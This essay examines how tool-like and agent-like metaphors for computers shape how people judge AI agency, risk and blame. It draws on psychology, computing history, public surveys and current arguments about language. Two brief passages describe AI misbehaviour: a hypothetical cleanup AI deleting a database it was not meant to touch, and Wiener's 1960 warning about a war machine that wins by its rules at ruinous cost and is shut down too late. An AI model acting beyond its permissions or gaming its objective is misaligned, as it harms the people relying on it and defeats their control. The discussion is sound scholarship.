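# How mental models and metaphors of computers shape judgements of AI agency and risk

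## Mental models, metaphors and the attribution of agency

People rarely study how a new technology works. They understand it by comparing it to something they already know, and the oldest comparison for computers is a tool, a passive instrument that does what its user wants. In psychology, a mental model is the simplified inner picture of a thing that a person uses to predict what it will do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fit the mental model of a tool less well than earlier software did, because some of them now work out for themselves how to meet a request. Researchers in psychology, law and human-computer interaction therefore ask whether people's mental models change how much agency they see in AI systems, how dangerous they think the systems are, and whom they blame for harm.

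Suppose a company gives an AI system access to its servers and asks it to tidy up the files, and the system deletes a database the company still needed. Two employees could describe the same log file differently and both be right. One might report that somebody set up the cleanup tool badly and gave it write access to a folder it should never have touched. The other might report that the AI mistook the database for clutter and deleted it without asking.

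A manager who hears the tool version will ask who configured the software, who approved the permissions and why there was no backup, and will then tighten the permissions. A manager who hears the agent version will ask what the system was trying to do, whether it had any indication that the deletion was permanent, and what it might delete next. That manager will look at how the system interprets its instructions and perhaps add a rule that it never works alone. Both responses are reasonable, but if the manager only tightens permissions, the system may reach the same bad result by another route, and if the manager only studies the system's choices, the folder may remain accessible to it.

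### What a mental model is

The term "mental model" has two uses. Johnson-Laird, in *Mental models* (1983), argued that people understand the world by building inner replicas of the relations among objects and events. Kenneth Craik had proposed something similar forty years earlier (*What are mental models?*). These replicas can be short-lived. For example, a person told that a ball is on a table pictures the arrangement and can infer that the table is under the ball. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, distinguishes these temporary models from longer-lasting knowledge of how a device or domain works, which people use to explain and predict. The longer-lasting kind is the one relevant to AI.

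Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguished the user's mental model of a machine from the conceptual model, the accurate and consistent account that designers and teachers devise. The two often have little to do with each other. Norman watched people use pocket calculators and found that their models were incomplete and included ideas taken from other machines. They pressed the clear button several times, even on calculators that needed no clearing, and some knew that the extra presses were superstition. One crude rule for every calculator was easier to remember than an exact rule for each. Norman argued that a mental model has to be workable but is usually not accurate.

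A workable but wrong model fails on particular questions, and the standard example is the household thermostat. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on or off, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap or a gas pedal, so a higher setting produces more heat per minute. Someone who believes the valve theory and comes home to a cold house might turn the dial to 85 degrees Fahrenheit, expecting the air to reach 68 sooner. The air reaches 68 at the same time as it would have with the dial set to 68, then keeps warming until someone turns the dial back.

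Kempton made a rough estimate from small samples that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of the 12 people he interviewed closely, two held the theory in full and at least three in part. He also drew on an unpublished survey of 43 college students in Massachusetts, of whom between 24 and 46 percent would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted. The share depended on which analogous situations they had been asked about beforehand, so thinking about a comparison may be enough to shift the model a person uses. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found distinct and inaccurate models of heating systems, but only one of Kempton's two theories, the feedback theory, clearly fitted what people believed about their thermostats.

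The theories plausibly changed what people did, but this is an inference. Kempton had hourly thermostat records from 26 New Jersey townhouses and compared two of the households. One changed the setting around mealtimes and bedtime. The other changed it at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, as a believer in the valve theory might. But Kempton could not interview either household, and he conceded that the constant adjusting might equally have come from a domestic quarrel about the temperature.

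The two theories of the thermostat also can't be ranked simply as right and wrong. The valve theory correctly implies that lower settings burn less fuel, whereas one woman told Kempton that her husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, would argue at length that turning the heat down at night saved nothing. Yet heating engineers accept the feedback theory as roughly correct, and it is based on a more humanlike picture of the thermostat. Kempton noticed people talking of the thermostat as feeling cold, and inferred that they imagined it as "a little person with a switch". In this case anthropomorphism, or ascribing human characteristics to something that is not human, came closer to the mechanism than the valve theory's picture of a passive tool.

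### How metaphors supply the model

People build many of these models from analogies. Kempton's clearest believer in the valve theory, a well-educated man he calls Bill, explained his thermostat by comparing it to gas pedals, electric mixers and faucets. A metaphor describes one thing as another and gives the first some of the second's features. An analogy differs slightly, but the same process seems to underlie both, so "metaphor" refers to both here.

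Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, set out rules for which knowledge an analogy transfers from a familiar thing, the base, to an unfamiliar one, the target. The listener first pairs each object b₁, b₂ in the base with an object t₁, t₂ in the target. The listener then transfers relations, which hold between two or more objects, but not attributes, which describe a single object. R(b₁, b₂) in the base therefore suggests R(t₁, t₂) in the target. Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system will conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

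People also leave some relations out of an analogy. The sun is hotter and more massive than its planets, yet people transfer only the difference in mass to the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to an interconnected system. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another, whereas the sun's heat plays no part in keeping the planets in orbit. Gentner (2025) finds general agreement that analogies work by this kind of mapping, though the theory is her own.

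Under these rules, the base for "AI is a tool" might be a carpenter with a hammer. The carpenter corresponds to the user and the hammer to the AI system, while the hammer's weight and wooden handle drop out. The mapping carries over a small causal system in which the carpenter wants a result and swings the hammer to get it, so a bad result traces back to the carpenter or to whoever made a faulty hammer. The hammer has no aim of its own in that system. If the base is a manager with an assistant, the manager states an aim, the assistant chooses the means, and any explanation of what happened includes the assistant's reasons. The questions asked by the two managers with the missing database follow from these two systems.

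There is some evidence that people use analogies to reason as well as to talk. Gentner's 2002 article describes a study of simple electric circuits in which some people pictured current as water in a pipe, with batteries as pumps and resistors as narrow stretches. Others pictured a crowd moving through a hall, with resistors as gates. The water model makes combinations of batteries easier to work out, while the crowd model helps with combinations of resistors. As expected, people predicted more accurately for the component their model suited. As Gentner describes it, though, these people already held their models, so the result is not evidence of what happens when people are given a new metaphor.

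Many metaphors are so familiar that people no longer notice them. Gentner and Clement cite Lakoff and Johnson's 1980 work, among others, on "whole systems of extended meanings", such as talk of national output rising and falling. Kempton used Lakoff and Johnson's methods to infer his informants' theories from their phrasing. Computing has many such metaphors, including "memory", which suggests a mind, and "commands", which suggest a servant.

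A frame is a way of presenting something that emphasizes some features and leaves out others. It is broader than a metaphor because it doesn't need a comparison. "The database disappeared during a cleanup" is a frame that leaves out who or what deleted the database. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of how metaphors affect policy, collects 55 analogies for AI, including "tool" and "agent". Officials who frame AI systems as products, for instance, will naturally turn to product-safety law, which in LawAI's view misses risks that arise while a developer is still building the system. The review treats such effects as resistible, and cites an experiment in which metaphors for crime shifted people's policy preferences without overturning the majority view.

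The metaphors and frames used to describe a system can differ from the mental models people have of it. An office worker may hear every day that the company's AI is a teammate and still think of it as a fancier spreadsheet. Changing the description of a system in a study therefore does not show that anyone's mental model of it has changed.

### Three senses of agency

"The AI deleted the database" can mean three different things. At the least, the wording is agentive, meaning that the AI is the subject of an active verb. This commits the speaker to very little, since we can also say that lightning destroyed a server. A stronger reading is that the AI was pursuing a goal and chose the deletion as a means to it. A cat at a closed door is an agent in this sense, because it wants to get out and will try howling if scratching fails. The strongest reading is that the AI is morally answerable, as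 most adults are and cats are not, so that it would make sense to demand its reasons and to blame it.

Making a computer system the subject of an active verb does not imply that it has goals, and having goals would not by itself make it morally answerable. Listeners may still draw both inferences. Here, "attributed agency" means how far people judge that a system plans, chooses and acts, whether or not it does. Moral answerability is a separate judgement, which attributed agency might influence.

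Even explicit talk of a machine's goals is weak evidence that the speaker believes it has them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can take this stance towards a clock or a car, and think of it as having "a mind of its own", while understanding that a real mind might require something like a brain. An employee who complains that the AI "wanted" the database gone may be doing the same.

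### Agency and experience

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) studied how people sort things that might have minds. They analysed 2,399 surveys completed by visitors to a website, who compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity or one personal judgement, for example which of two characters was more capable of feeling pain. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups capacities whose ratings rise and fall together across the characters.

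The capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and accounted for 88 percent of the variation. Agency covered seven, including self-control, planning and memory, and accounted for 8 percent. An entity can rate much higher on one dimension than the other. Respondents, for example, attributed a great deal of agency but little experience to God.

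Agency and experience also correlated with different moral judgements. The more agency respondents attributed to a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). Their reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues connect this with an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong.

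The punishment result is weaker evidence than it appears to be that attributed agency brings blame. The correlations are based on only 13 characters, one of them a machine. In addition, one of the seven agency capacities was morality, which the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) explains as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". A measure of agency that includes morality will naturally correlate with deserving punishment. To test whether goal pursuit alone attracts blame, a study has to measure it separately from morality.

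The number of dimensions is also in dispute. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people see two core components in mental life, and other researchers have found one dimension or three. Still, agency and experience help to distinguish two terms that are common in discussions of AI. Autonomy, a system's freedom from outside control in setting its goals or choosing its means, belongs with agency. The fit is loose, since a system could plan and remember very well while a person approved its every step. Sentience, the capacity to feel (for instance, to suffer or enjoy), belongs with experience.

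People do not judge an AI's autonomy and sentience separately. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four vignette experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a short text and then answer the same questions. The texts described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI autonomous made it seem more sentient. Calling it sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was larger. This makes it difficult to study agency alone, because a description that makes an AI sound like an agent may also make it sound as though it can feel.

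### The chain of claims

According to the argument about the tool picture, how people picture an AI system affects how much agency they attribute to it. Attributed agency then affects perceived risk, meaning how dangerous they judge the system to be, and whom they blame when something goes wrong. If both claims hold, an employee who thinks of the cleanup system as a tool will see little planning in the deletion, worry less about a repeat and blame whoever configured the software. A colleague who thinks of it as an agent will worry more and direct some of the blame at the AI.

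Any step in this argument could be wrong. People may call an AI system a tool and still expect it to scheme, or call it an assistant without expecting it to. The causation could also be reversed, with people who already fear AI describing it as an agent because that suits their fear. Perceived risk may have little to do with agency, since people consider dynamite dangerous although it has no goals. Blaming the AI more may not mean blaming people less. An employee who faults the AI for deleting a database may fault the manager just as much for giving it access to the servers.

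## The computer as tool and as thinking machine, from the 1840s to now

The idea of the computer as an obedient tool is older than any working computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added notes of her own that were longer than the article. In the last note, she cautioned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

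In an earlier note, Lovelace suggested that the engine might go beyond arithmetic and compose elaborate music, if someone could put the rules of harmony into a form it could work on. So her remark means that people supply the rules, and it can hardly mean that the machine produces nothing new. Much of the later argument depends on whether people also know what their rules will produce, which is a separate question.

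Alan Turing took up that question in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he listed Lovelace's remark among the objections to the idea that machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the remark described the machine she knew and did not rule out building one that learns. To a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what to expect of them or had done so carelessly. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

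Turing expected critics to reply that when a machine surprised him, the surprise was his own doing and no credit to the machine. They may be right, but who gets the credit matters little when judging how dangerous a machine is. Later in the paper, he proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and teaching it. He noted that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. This machine would follow rules, as Lovelace's engine did, but while the engine did what people knew how to order, nobody would have written down most of what Turing's machine ended up doing.

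### The electronic brain

By the time Turing wrote, newspapers had been calling computers brains for several years. In February 1946 the US War Department (1946) announced ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania had built to calculate artillery firing tables. In its press release, the department described ENIAC as both a thinking machine and a tool. It called ENIAC a "mathematical robot", but also reported the sponsors' view that the machine could carry out many logical operations but could not think creatively. A mathematician, physicist or engineer still had to analyse each problem and set up the sequence of steps.

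Newspapers mostly kept the robot comparison and left out the qualification. In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) examined 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the words in their headlines. The recurring nouns were "brain", "robot", "human", "calculator" and "computer". One Philadelphia paper said the machine thought faster than Einstein, while the *New York Post* told readers that it would not look after the baby yet. *Time* called it the latest and greatest "mechanical brain" and, a sentence or so later, a huge gadget.

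The people who built and used the machines objected. When a high school student wrote to John Mauchly, co-inventor of ENIAC, about doing algebra on a computer, he replied that a calculating machine knows only arithmetic, not algebra, and that a person must first know which arithmetic he wants done. Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, wrote about it for *Nature*. When the London *Times* reported his article under the headline "An Electronic Brain", he wrote to the editor to complain about the term. In a newspaper interview that November about a planned British computer, Turing also played down the idea that the machine could be a complete substitute for the human brain. This is more consistent with his later paper than it seems, since a machine might think without replacing a person.

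Government officials and researchers also promoted the idea of the computer as a thinking machine, although Martin contrasts careful engineers with an excitable press. She records that a British government research department headed a press release "New Automatic Brain". *Imagining the Thinking Machine* argues that leading AI researchers spread the idea from the early 1950s on, in articles for *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*. The phrase "giant brain" may also have been rarer at first than its later fame suggests. In a quick search of the *New York Times*, a contributor to the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group for historians of computing, found only one use before 1949.

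Martin thinks the headlines shaped attitudes for decades, and points out that surveys in 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 all found a significant number of people who still thought of computers as awesome thinking machines. The surveys show that the belief lasted, but not where it came from, since the same people had also seen films about robots and, by the later surveys, used computers at work. Testing Martin's claim would require surveys of the public from just before and just after the ENIAC announcement, and nobody seems to have done them.

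The brain in these headlines was also not quite an agent. It calculated at great speed and perhaps never erred, but few headline writers gave it aims of its own. The threat it posed to readers was the loss of their jobs. In one 1950s cartoon, a boss tells an employee that he isn't paid to think because the company has an electronic brain for that. Yood, whose research Penn State describes, suggests that the brain image was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential. Mangrum, in *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?*, finds the same worry about jobs in a Broadway play of the period, in which the women in an office fight the threat of unemployment as soon as they learn why a computer is coming.

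### What IBM told its customers

In a well-known story, IBM responded to this fear by promoting the picture of the computer as a tool. According to the trade publication IT Jungle (2014), orders for the IBM 701 dried up when managers realised that the machine might replace them too. IBM then announced that it was suspending research into artificial intelligence and sent its sales staff to assure customers that "computers can only do what we program them to do". Users and developers accepted this without question for the next fifty years, according to the article.

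The core of the story may well be true, but its details do not fit together. The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, and by then IBM had already announced the successor to the 701. The company's research also continued after that. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had written a program that learned to play checkers, and in 1959 he published the results in IBM's research journal. He reported that after eight to ten hours of play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. A magazine's retelling half a century later is weak evidence that the sales script existed, and even weaker evidence that the script is why people came to believe its message.

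Samuel's defence of the view in *Science* a year later is firmer evidence that someone at IBM held it.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science* in 1960, when computer use was growing quickly. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers were using seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Wiener argued that the new machines could go beyond their designers' limitations, and that this made them both effective and dangerous.

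His main example was a learning machine that people had put in charge of a push-button nuclear war. If its makers program it to win, as in a game, it may find a strategy that counts as winning under the rules even though the people it was supposed to protect do not survive. Because the machine works much faster than its makers can follow, they may realize too late that they should turn it off. The machine obeys its makers' instructions throughout, and the harm arises because those instructions differ from what they wanted.

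Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* a few months later with the word "refutation" in its title. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from those by the programmer's rules. Samuel allowed that a program might one day change those rules, or even design a better machine than itself, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. He held that there must logically remain a gap between a machine that elaborates human wishes in this way and one with a will of its own.

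Samuel and Wiener agreed more than the word "refutation" suggests, since both held that a machine follows its program. Samuel inferred from this that the idea of machines escaping our control amounts to a belief in magic. But the danger Wiener warned of does not require a will, and a machine that derives subsidiary intentions by rules could derive exactly the ruinous strategy he described. Although Samuel denied that machines have a will, his "subsidiary intentions" come close to the middle sense of agency, in which a system pursues a goal and chooses the means to it.

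Samuel had a better case about responsibility, though that was not his main subject. If every intention in the machine traces back to a programmer, then plausibly so does responsibility for what the machine does. A person can agree with Samuel that people must answer for the machine and with Wiener that those people may not be able to control it. Thinking of the computer as a tool tends to blur the difference between responsibility and control, because a carpenter using a hammer both controls the blow and is responsible for it.

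### Tools to think with

In the Soviet Union, a view like Samuel's became dominant for political and philosophical reasons. LawAI recounts how anti-American campaigns of the early 1950s condemned cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and how Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines. The state and the military still valued computers, so the condemnation did not harm early hardware development.

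Soviet researchers turned towards using computers to manage large, complicated systems and away from imitating human thought. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then, the US military's research agency, DARPA, was some years into its Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme that aimed to build "machines that think".

This episode is the closest the history comes to a test of the tool picture's effects, since two countries had similar machines but different official views of them. It is a poor test because the campaign also hit genetics and linguistics, and scientists who avoided a condemned subject may have been protecting their jobs without having changed their minds. The episode does show that institutions have promoted the tool picture for their own reasons, so it doesn't arise simply from a lack of imagination. Soviet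 philosophers promoted it out of doctrine and, if the story about IBM is right, the company's sales department did so out of concern for its orders.

### Surveys from 1963 to 1984

The earliest good evidence of what the public thought about computers comes from a 1963 US national survey, which Robert Lee analysed in *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970). Respondents said how far they agreed with statements about the "electronic computer", and Lee ran a factor analysis on their answers. According to Noble and O'Connor's summary in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, the answers fell into two groups, one treating the computer as an instrument of human purposes and the other as a relatively autonomous entity. Statements in the second group included the claims that computers can think like a human being, that there is no limit to what they can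 do, and that electronic brains are "kind of strange and frightening".

Lee found that the two sets of beliefs were independent. How strongly someone agreed that computers are useful instruments did little to predict whether that person also thought they were uncanny. A respondent in 1963 could hold both beliefs or neither, which is a problem for any argument that assumes each person sees the computer either as a tool or as a thinking machine.

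A survey from the next decade produced similar results. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reports on 843 questionnaires that the magazine *Creative Computing* collected in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975. About a third of the respondents had some training or experience with computers. One of the 17 statements read "Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe". In the magazine's printed table, 72.6 percent of adults and 61.3 percent of young people mostly or strongly agreed, while 14.7 and 23.4 percent disagreed.

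In the same table, 91.6 percent of the adults agreed that a person today cannot escape the influence of computers. Since 72.6 percent agreed with the earlier statement, at least 64 percent must have agreed with both. Hardly anyone would say that people cannot escape the influence of a hammer. These adults may have been thinking of banks and governments that use computers, in which case they could still have seen the computer itself as a tool. But their answers at least suggest that people can call something a tool and still find it powerful.

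Respondents also tended to blame people for computer errors. Some 67 percent of adults and 72 percent of young people agreed that programmers and operators make mistakes but that computers are, for the most part, error free. The magazine counted agreement as the correct answer.

Ahl writes that young people made up 36 percent of the survey sample, but the table lists 300 adults and 543 young people. Adults are 36 percent of that total, so the text probably has the groups swapped. A magazine about computers is also unlikely to have reached a fair cross-section of either country, so the gap between adults and young people is more informative than the individual percentages. Creative Computing took the gap to mean that young people saw computers doing much more than dull, repetitive work, and suspected that this was also why they were more fearful.

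Later surveys found Lee's tool factor more often than the thinking machine factor. Noble and O'Connor describe a 1982 study by Zoltan and Chapanis of accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore. The first group of answers closely resembled Lee's tool factor, and the second was about computers being cold, impersonal and dehumanizing. Morrison repeated Lee's study with students at the University of New England in Australia and published the results in 1983. The largest factor there differed from both of Lee's and combined fears that computers would take jobs and dehumanize people with doubts about their reliability and their power over individual lives.

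Morrison found that his students disagreed with one another most about the harm computers might do. The largest factor in such an analysis accounts for more of the differences among respondents than any other. A belief that everyone shares produces no differences and so no factor, which means the result does not show that Australians had stopped thinking of computers as tools.

Factor names also need care, because researchers choose them after seeing which statements cluster. Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, gave 100 statements to 121 undergraduates in Illinois and found five factors. He summed up the first as seeing computers as "servants of man", but none of its five statements is about whether computers serve anyone. They cover such things as whether computers devalue people, increase human freedom, or threaten society less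 than the industrial revolution did. The factors themselves might not reappear in a second sample, because the study had barely more respondents than statements.

Noble and O'Connor's own survey shows that people can distrust computers in general and still be willing to use a particular one. In April 1984 they questioned users of a new computer catalogue at the University of New England's library, on the same terminals that ran the catalogue, and got 271 usable responses. Almost 96 percent accepted the catalogue. The same people varied widely in how much they distrusted computers, which the survey measured with statements such as one saying that computers have minds of their own that the user is powerless to alter. Those who distrusted computers most said they were a little less likely to use the catalogue again, but even they expected to use it.

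### What Americans compare AI to

All these surveys gave respondents a sentence and asked whether they agreed. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked people for their own metaphors. Participants were told that people often use metaphors for abstract concepts such as AI, then asked "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and given a sentence to complete that began "AI is like". The instructions stressed that this was not a test of knowledge. About 1,000 Americans answered each month between May 2023 and August 2024, except for four months lost to technical problems. They came from an online panel and closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age.

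Cheng and colleagues discarded unusable answers, including some that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20. The table gives the six most common groups and four rarer ones that matter for trust or for the trend over time.

| AI is like a ... | Share of metaphors | Trend, 2023–24 |
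|---|---|---|
| tool | 10% | no significant change |
| brain | 10% | no significant change |
| search engine | 9% | fell |
| assistant | 8% | rose |
| robot | 8% | rose |
| computer | 7% | fell |
| teacher | 3% | rose |
| friend | 2% | rose |
| god | 1% | rose |
| thief | 0.5% | no significant change |

About one metaphor in ten was a tool, such as a calculator, an engine or a Swiss Army knife, and the brain of the 1946 headlines was just as common. Samuel's genie and other mystical figures appeared in 4 percent of the answers. The 10 percent for tools can't be compared directly with the 73 percent of adults who accepted the hammer and lathe comparison in 1975, because agreeing with a comparison is much easier than thinking of one. Someone who wrote "search engine" in 2023 might have readily accepted "tool", so the lower figure doesn't show that the tool picture had collapsed.

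Individual answers often mixed the metaphors of tool and thinking machine. One person in the computer group wrote of "a computer actively thinking", and one in the search engine group imagined Google pretending to be a human. Lee's respondents could agree with statements from both of his factors, and some of Cheng's combined both views in a single sentence. Counting the groups is therefore a risky way to estimate how many Americans see AI as a tool and how many see it as an agent.

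Cheng and colleagues scored how humanlike each metaphor was using AnthroScore, an automatic measure of whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period. The researchers also scored how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound, based on how close its meaning was to lists of words that earlier research had linked to those qualities. Warmth rose by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent.

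The fall in competence could reflect a change in the metaphors people chose rather than a belief that AI was getting worse at its job. All the scores come from the same sentences, and "computer" was among the metaphors that scored highest for competence, while "friend" scored high for warmth but only middling for competence. If people switch from "computer" to "friend", warmth rises and competence falls, whatever they think of the answers they get. Different people also took part each month, so the trend describes the population, not changes in individuals' views.

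Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. The survey date, demographic differences and how often people used AI tools explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3 percent, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and anthropomorphism explained 6 percent more, leaving nearly four-fifths unexplained. In the full analysis, warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as frequency of use did. Anthropomorphism was also associated with more trust, but less strongly. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

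Humanlike metaphors for AI went with slightly more trust here, whereas one would expect less trust if they made people wary. The pattern does not hold for every group. Women and non-binary people gave more humanlike metaphors than men but trusted AI less, while older people and people of color gave more humanlike metaphors and trusted AI more. Whether a humanlike metaphor goes with trust may depend on what kind of human people have in mind, such as a friend or a thief.

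These results don't show what effect the metaphors have, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody who has had good results from a chatbot may call it a friend because they already trust it. Everyone also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so thinking up "thief" may have led a few people to report less trust. The survey measured trust and willingness to use AI, which are not the same as perceived risk, since a person can trust a chatbot with a recipe and still think that AI is dangerous.

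## The case for describing AI as a tool

Only about one in ten of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to a tool. A number of philosophers, linguists and computer scientists think the comparison should be much more common. Some say that AI systems lack properties an agent must have. Others object that describing the systems in human terms implies abilities nobody has demonstrated, or that a sentence about what "the AI" did leaves out the company that built it. Still others think people can govern a tool with existing methods. These arguments often appear together, but they rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

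### What an agent has to be

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that people should stay in control of AI and use it for their own purposes, because machines currently lack the features of an agent. She calls the opposing view erroneous but increasingly dominant. The historian Yuval Harari, for example, told *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent and not a tool because it is the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan instead defines an agent as something that acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, keeping one's own conduct directed towards a goal) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and motives). Samuel made a similar argument to hers in 1960 when he denied that a machine could have a will.

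Margaryan also rejects describing AI as a collaborator. She cites critics who hold that collaborators must have comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility, and that current AI systems lack these capacities.

Margaryan's definition of agency is a conceptual premise, since no experiment could show that an agent must be able to reflect on itself. It is also demanding enough to exclude the cat at the closed door, which presumably does not examine its motives. Harari and Margaryan may therefore disagree less than they appear to. He is talking about making decisions, which may require only a goal and a choice of means, while her definition is closer to moral answerability. Even if she is right that no AI system is an agent in her sense, an AI system might still delete a database as a means to a goal.

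Researchers can partly test whether machines lack the four features, and Margaryan allows for the answer to change by writing "currently". Forethought is probably the easiest to test, because a researcher can check whether a system prepares for a later step before reaching it. Intentionality is harder, because if a system writes out a plan and follows it, a sceptic can reply that it has only produced the kind of text that planners produce. More tests will not settle that disagreement, because it is about whether behaviour is enough for intention.

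Margaryan draws on *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, in which Ober and Tasioulas (2024) say they think Aristotle's ethics is the best available framework for dealing with AI. They start from human flourishing, which centres on exercising distinctively human capabilities. According to *The Lyceum Project*, a summary from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, people should think of AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help individuals and communities to flourish, not as beings with a moral standing comparable to humans'.

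This claim is about how people should treat AI and what they should build, so it doesn't depend on what machines can do now. Someone could believe that engineers will one day be able to build an artificial agent and still agree with Ober and Tasioulas that they should build tools instead.

### Words that claim too much

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they misled the researchers themselves most of all. He suggested calling the program's main loop "G0034" instead, and seeing whether its author could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding.

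Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures. When a program gets a high score on a reading benchmark, journalists may then write headlines saying that computers are getting better than humans at reading.

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) apply McDermott's criticism to today's chatbots. They object to verbs such as "think" and "understand" and to nouns such as "reasoning" and "skills". They argue that even "ignore" is misleading, because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. They also object to saying that a chatbot "lied" or "told" someone something, since both words imply an intention to communicate.

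In a longer paper for *First Monday*, Inie, Zukerman and Bender examined the wording of scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts. *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)* (Glessmer, 2026) lists the eight categories of humanlike language in their taxonomy. The words may present a system as having cognition, products of cognition (such as skills), emotions, a name or personal pronoun, or a body that "sees" and "consumes". They may also present it as communicating, acting, or filling a human role such as tutor.

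"Hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, has the more practical drawback of not identifying their cause. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) points out that the label covers problems as different as missing source material, unclear prompts, manipulated training data and plausible text that nobody verified. To prevent the next false statement, an engineer needs to know which of these problems caused the last one.

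The premise of the accuracy argument has a weaker and a stronger version. McDermott held a researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", so evidence could in principle justify the word "understand". Bender and Inie say that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. Their version is conceptual, so no benchmark result could refute it, but it also cannot be used to predict how well a system will perform. It therefore offers little reassurance to a manager who fears that a system will damage the company's servers.

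Bender and Inie also make the testable claim that humanlike wording leads people to trust systems too much. Both worked on *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the wording of a system's description influences the trust people report in it. *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines a broader version of the question. The link that Cheng and colleagues found between humanlike metaphors and trust is consistent with the claim but too weak to establish it.

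### Who drops out of the sentence

The accountability argument is that describing AI as an agent obscures the people responsible for its use. Brookings argues that when a policy says "AI makes a decision", the wording blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to use it. Suppose a benefits office cuts off a claimant after a program gives her a high fraud score. People chose the data that the program learned from, the score that counts as high, and the rule that a high score stops the payments. Saying "the AI cut off her benefits" leaves out these choices. Bender and Inie make the same complaint about phrases that put the system "in the driver's seat".

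Brookings adds that companies gain from this vagueness. Responsibility looks less clear when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and sold a model with known limitations. Humanlike verbs also make poor specifications. A government that orders a system able to "see an apple" has not told the supplier which images the system must handle or how many errors are acceptable.

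Part of this argument rests on the premise that people who read about an AI's decision will hold its developers and deployers less responsible, which experiments on blame can test. The other part concerns legal drafting and does not depend on how readers react. If a statute requires "the AI" to verify identities accurately and names no company or agency, a regulator has nobody to fine.

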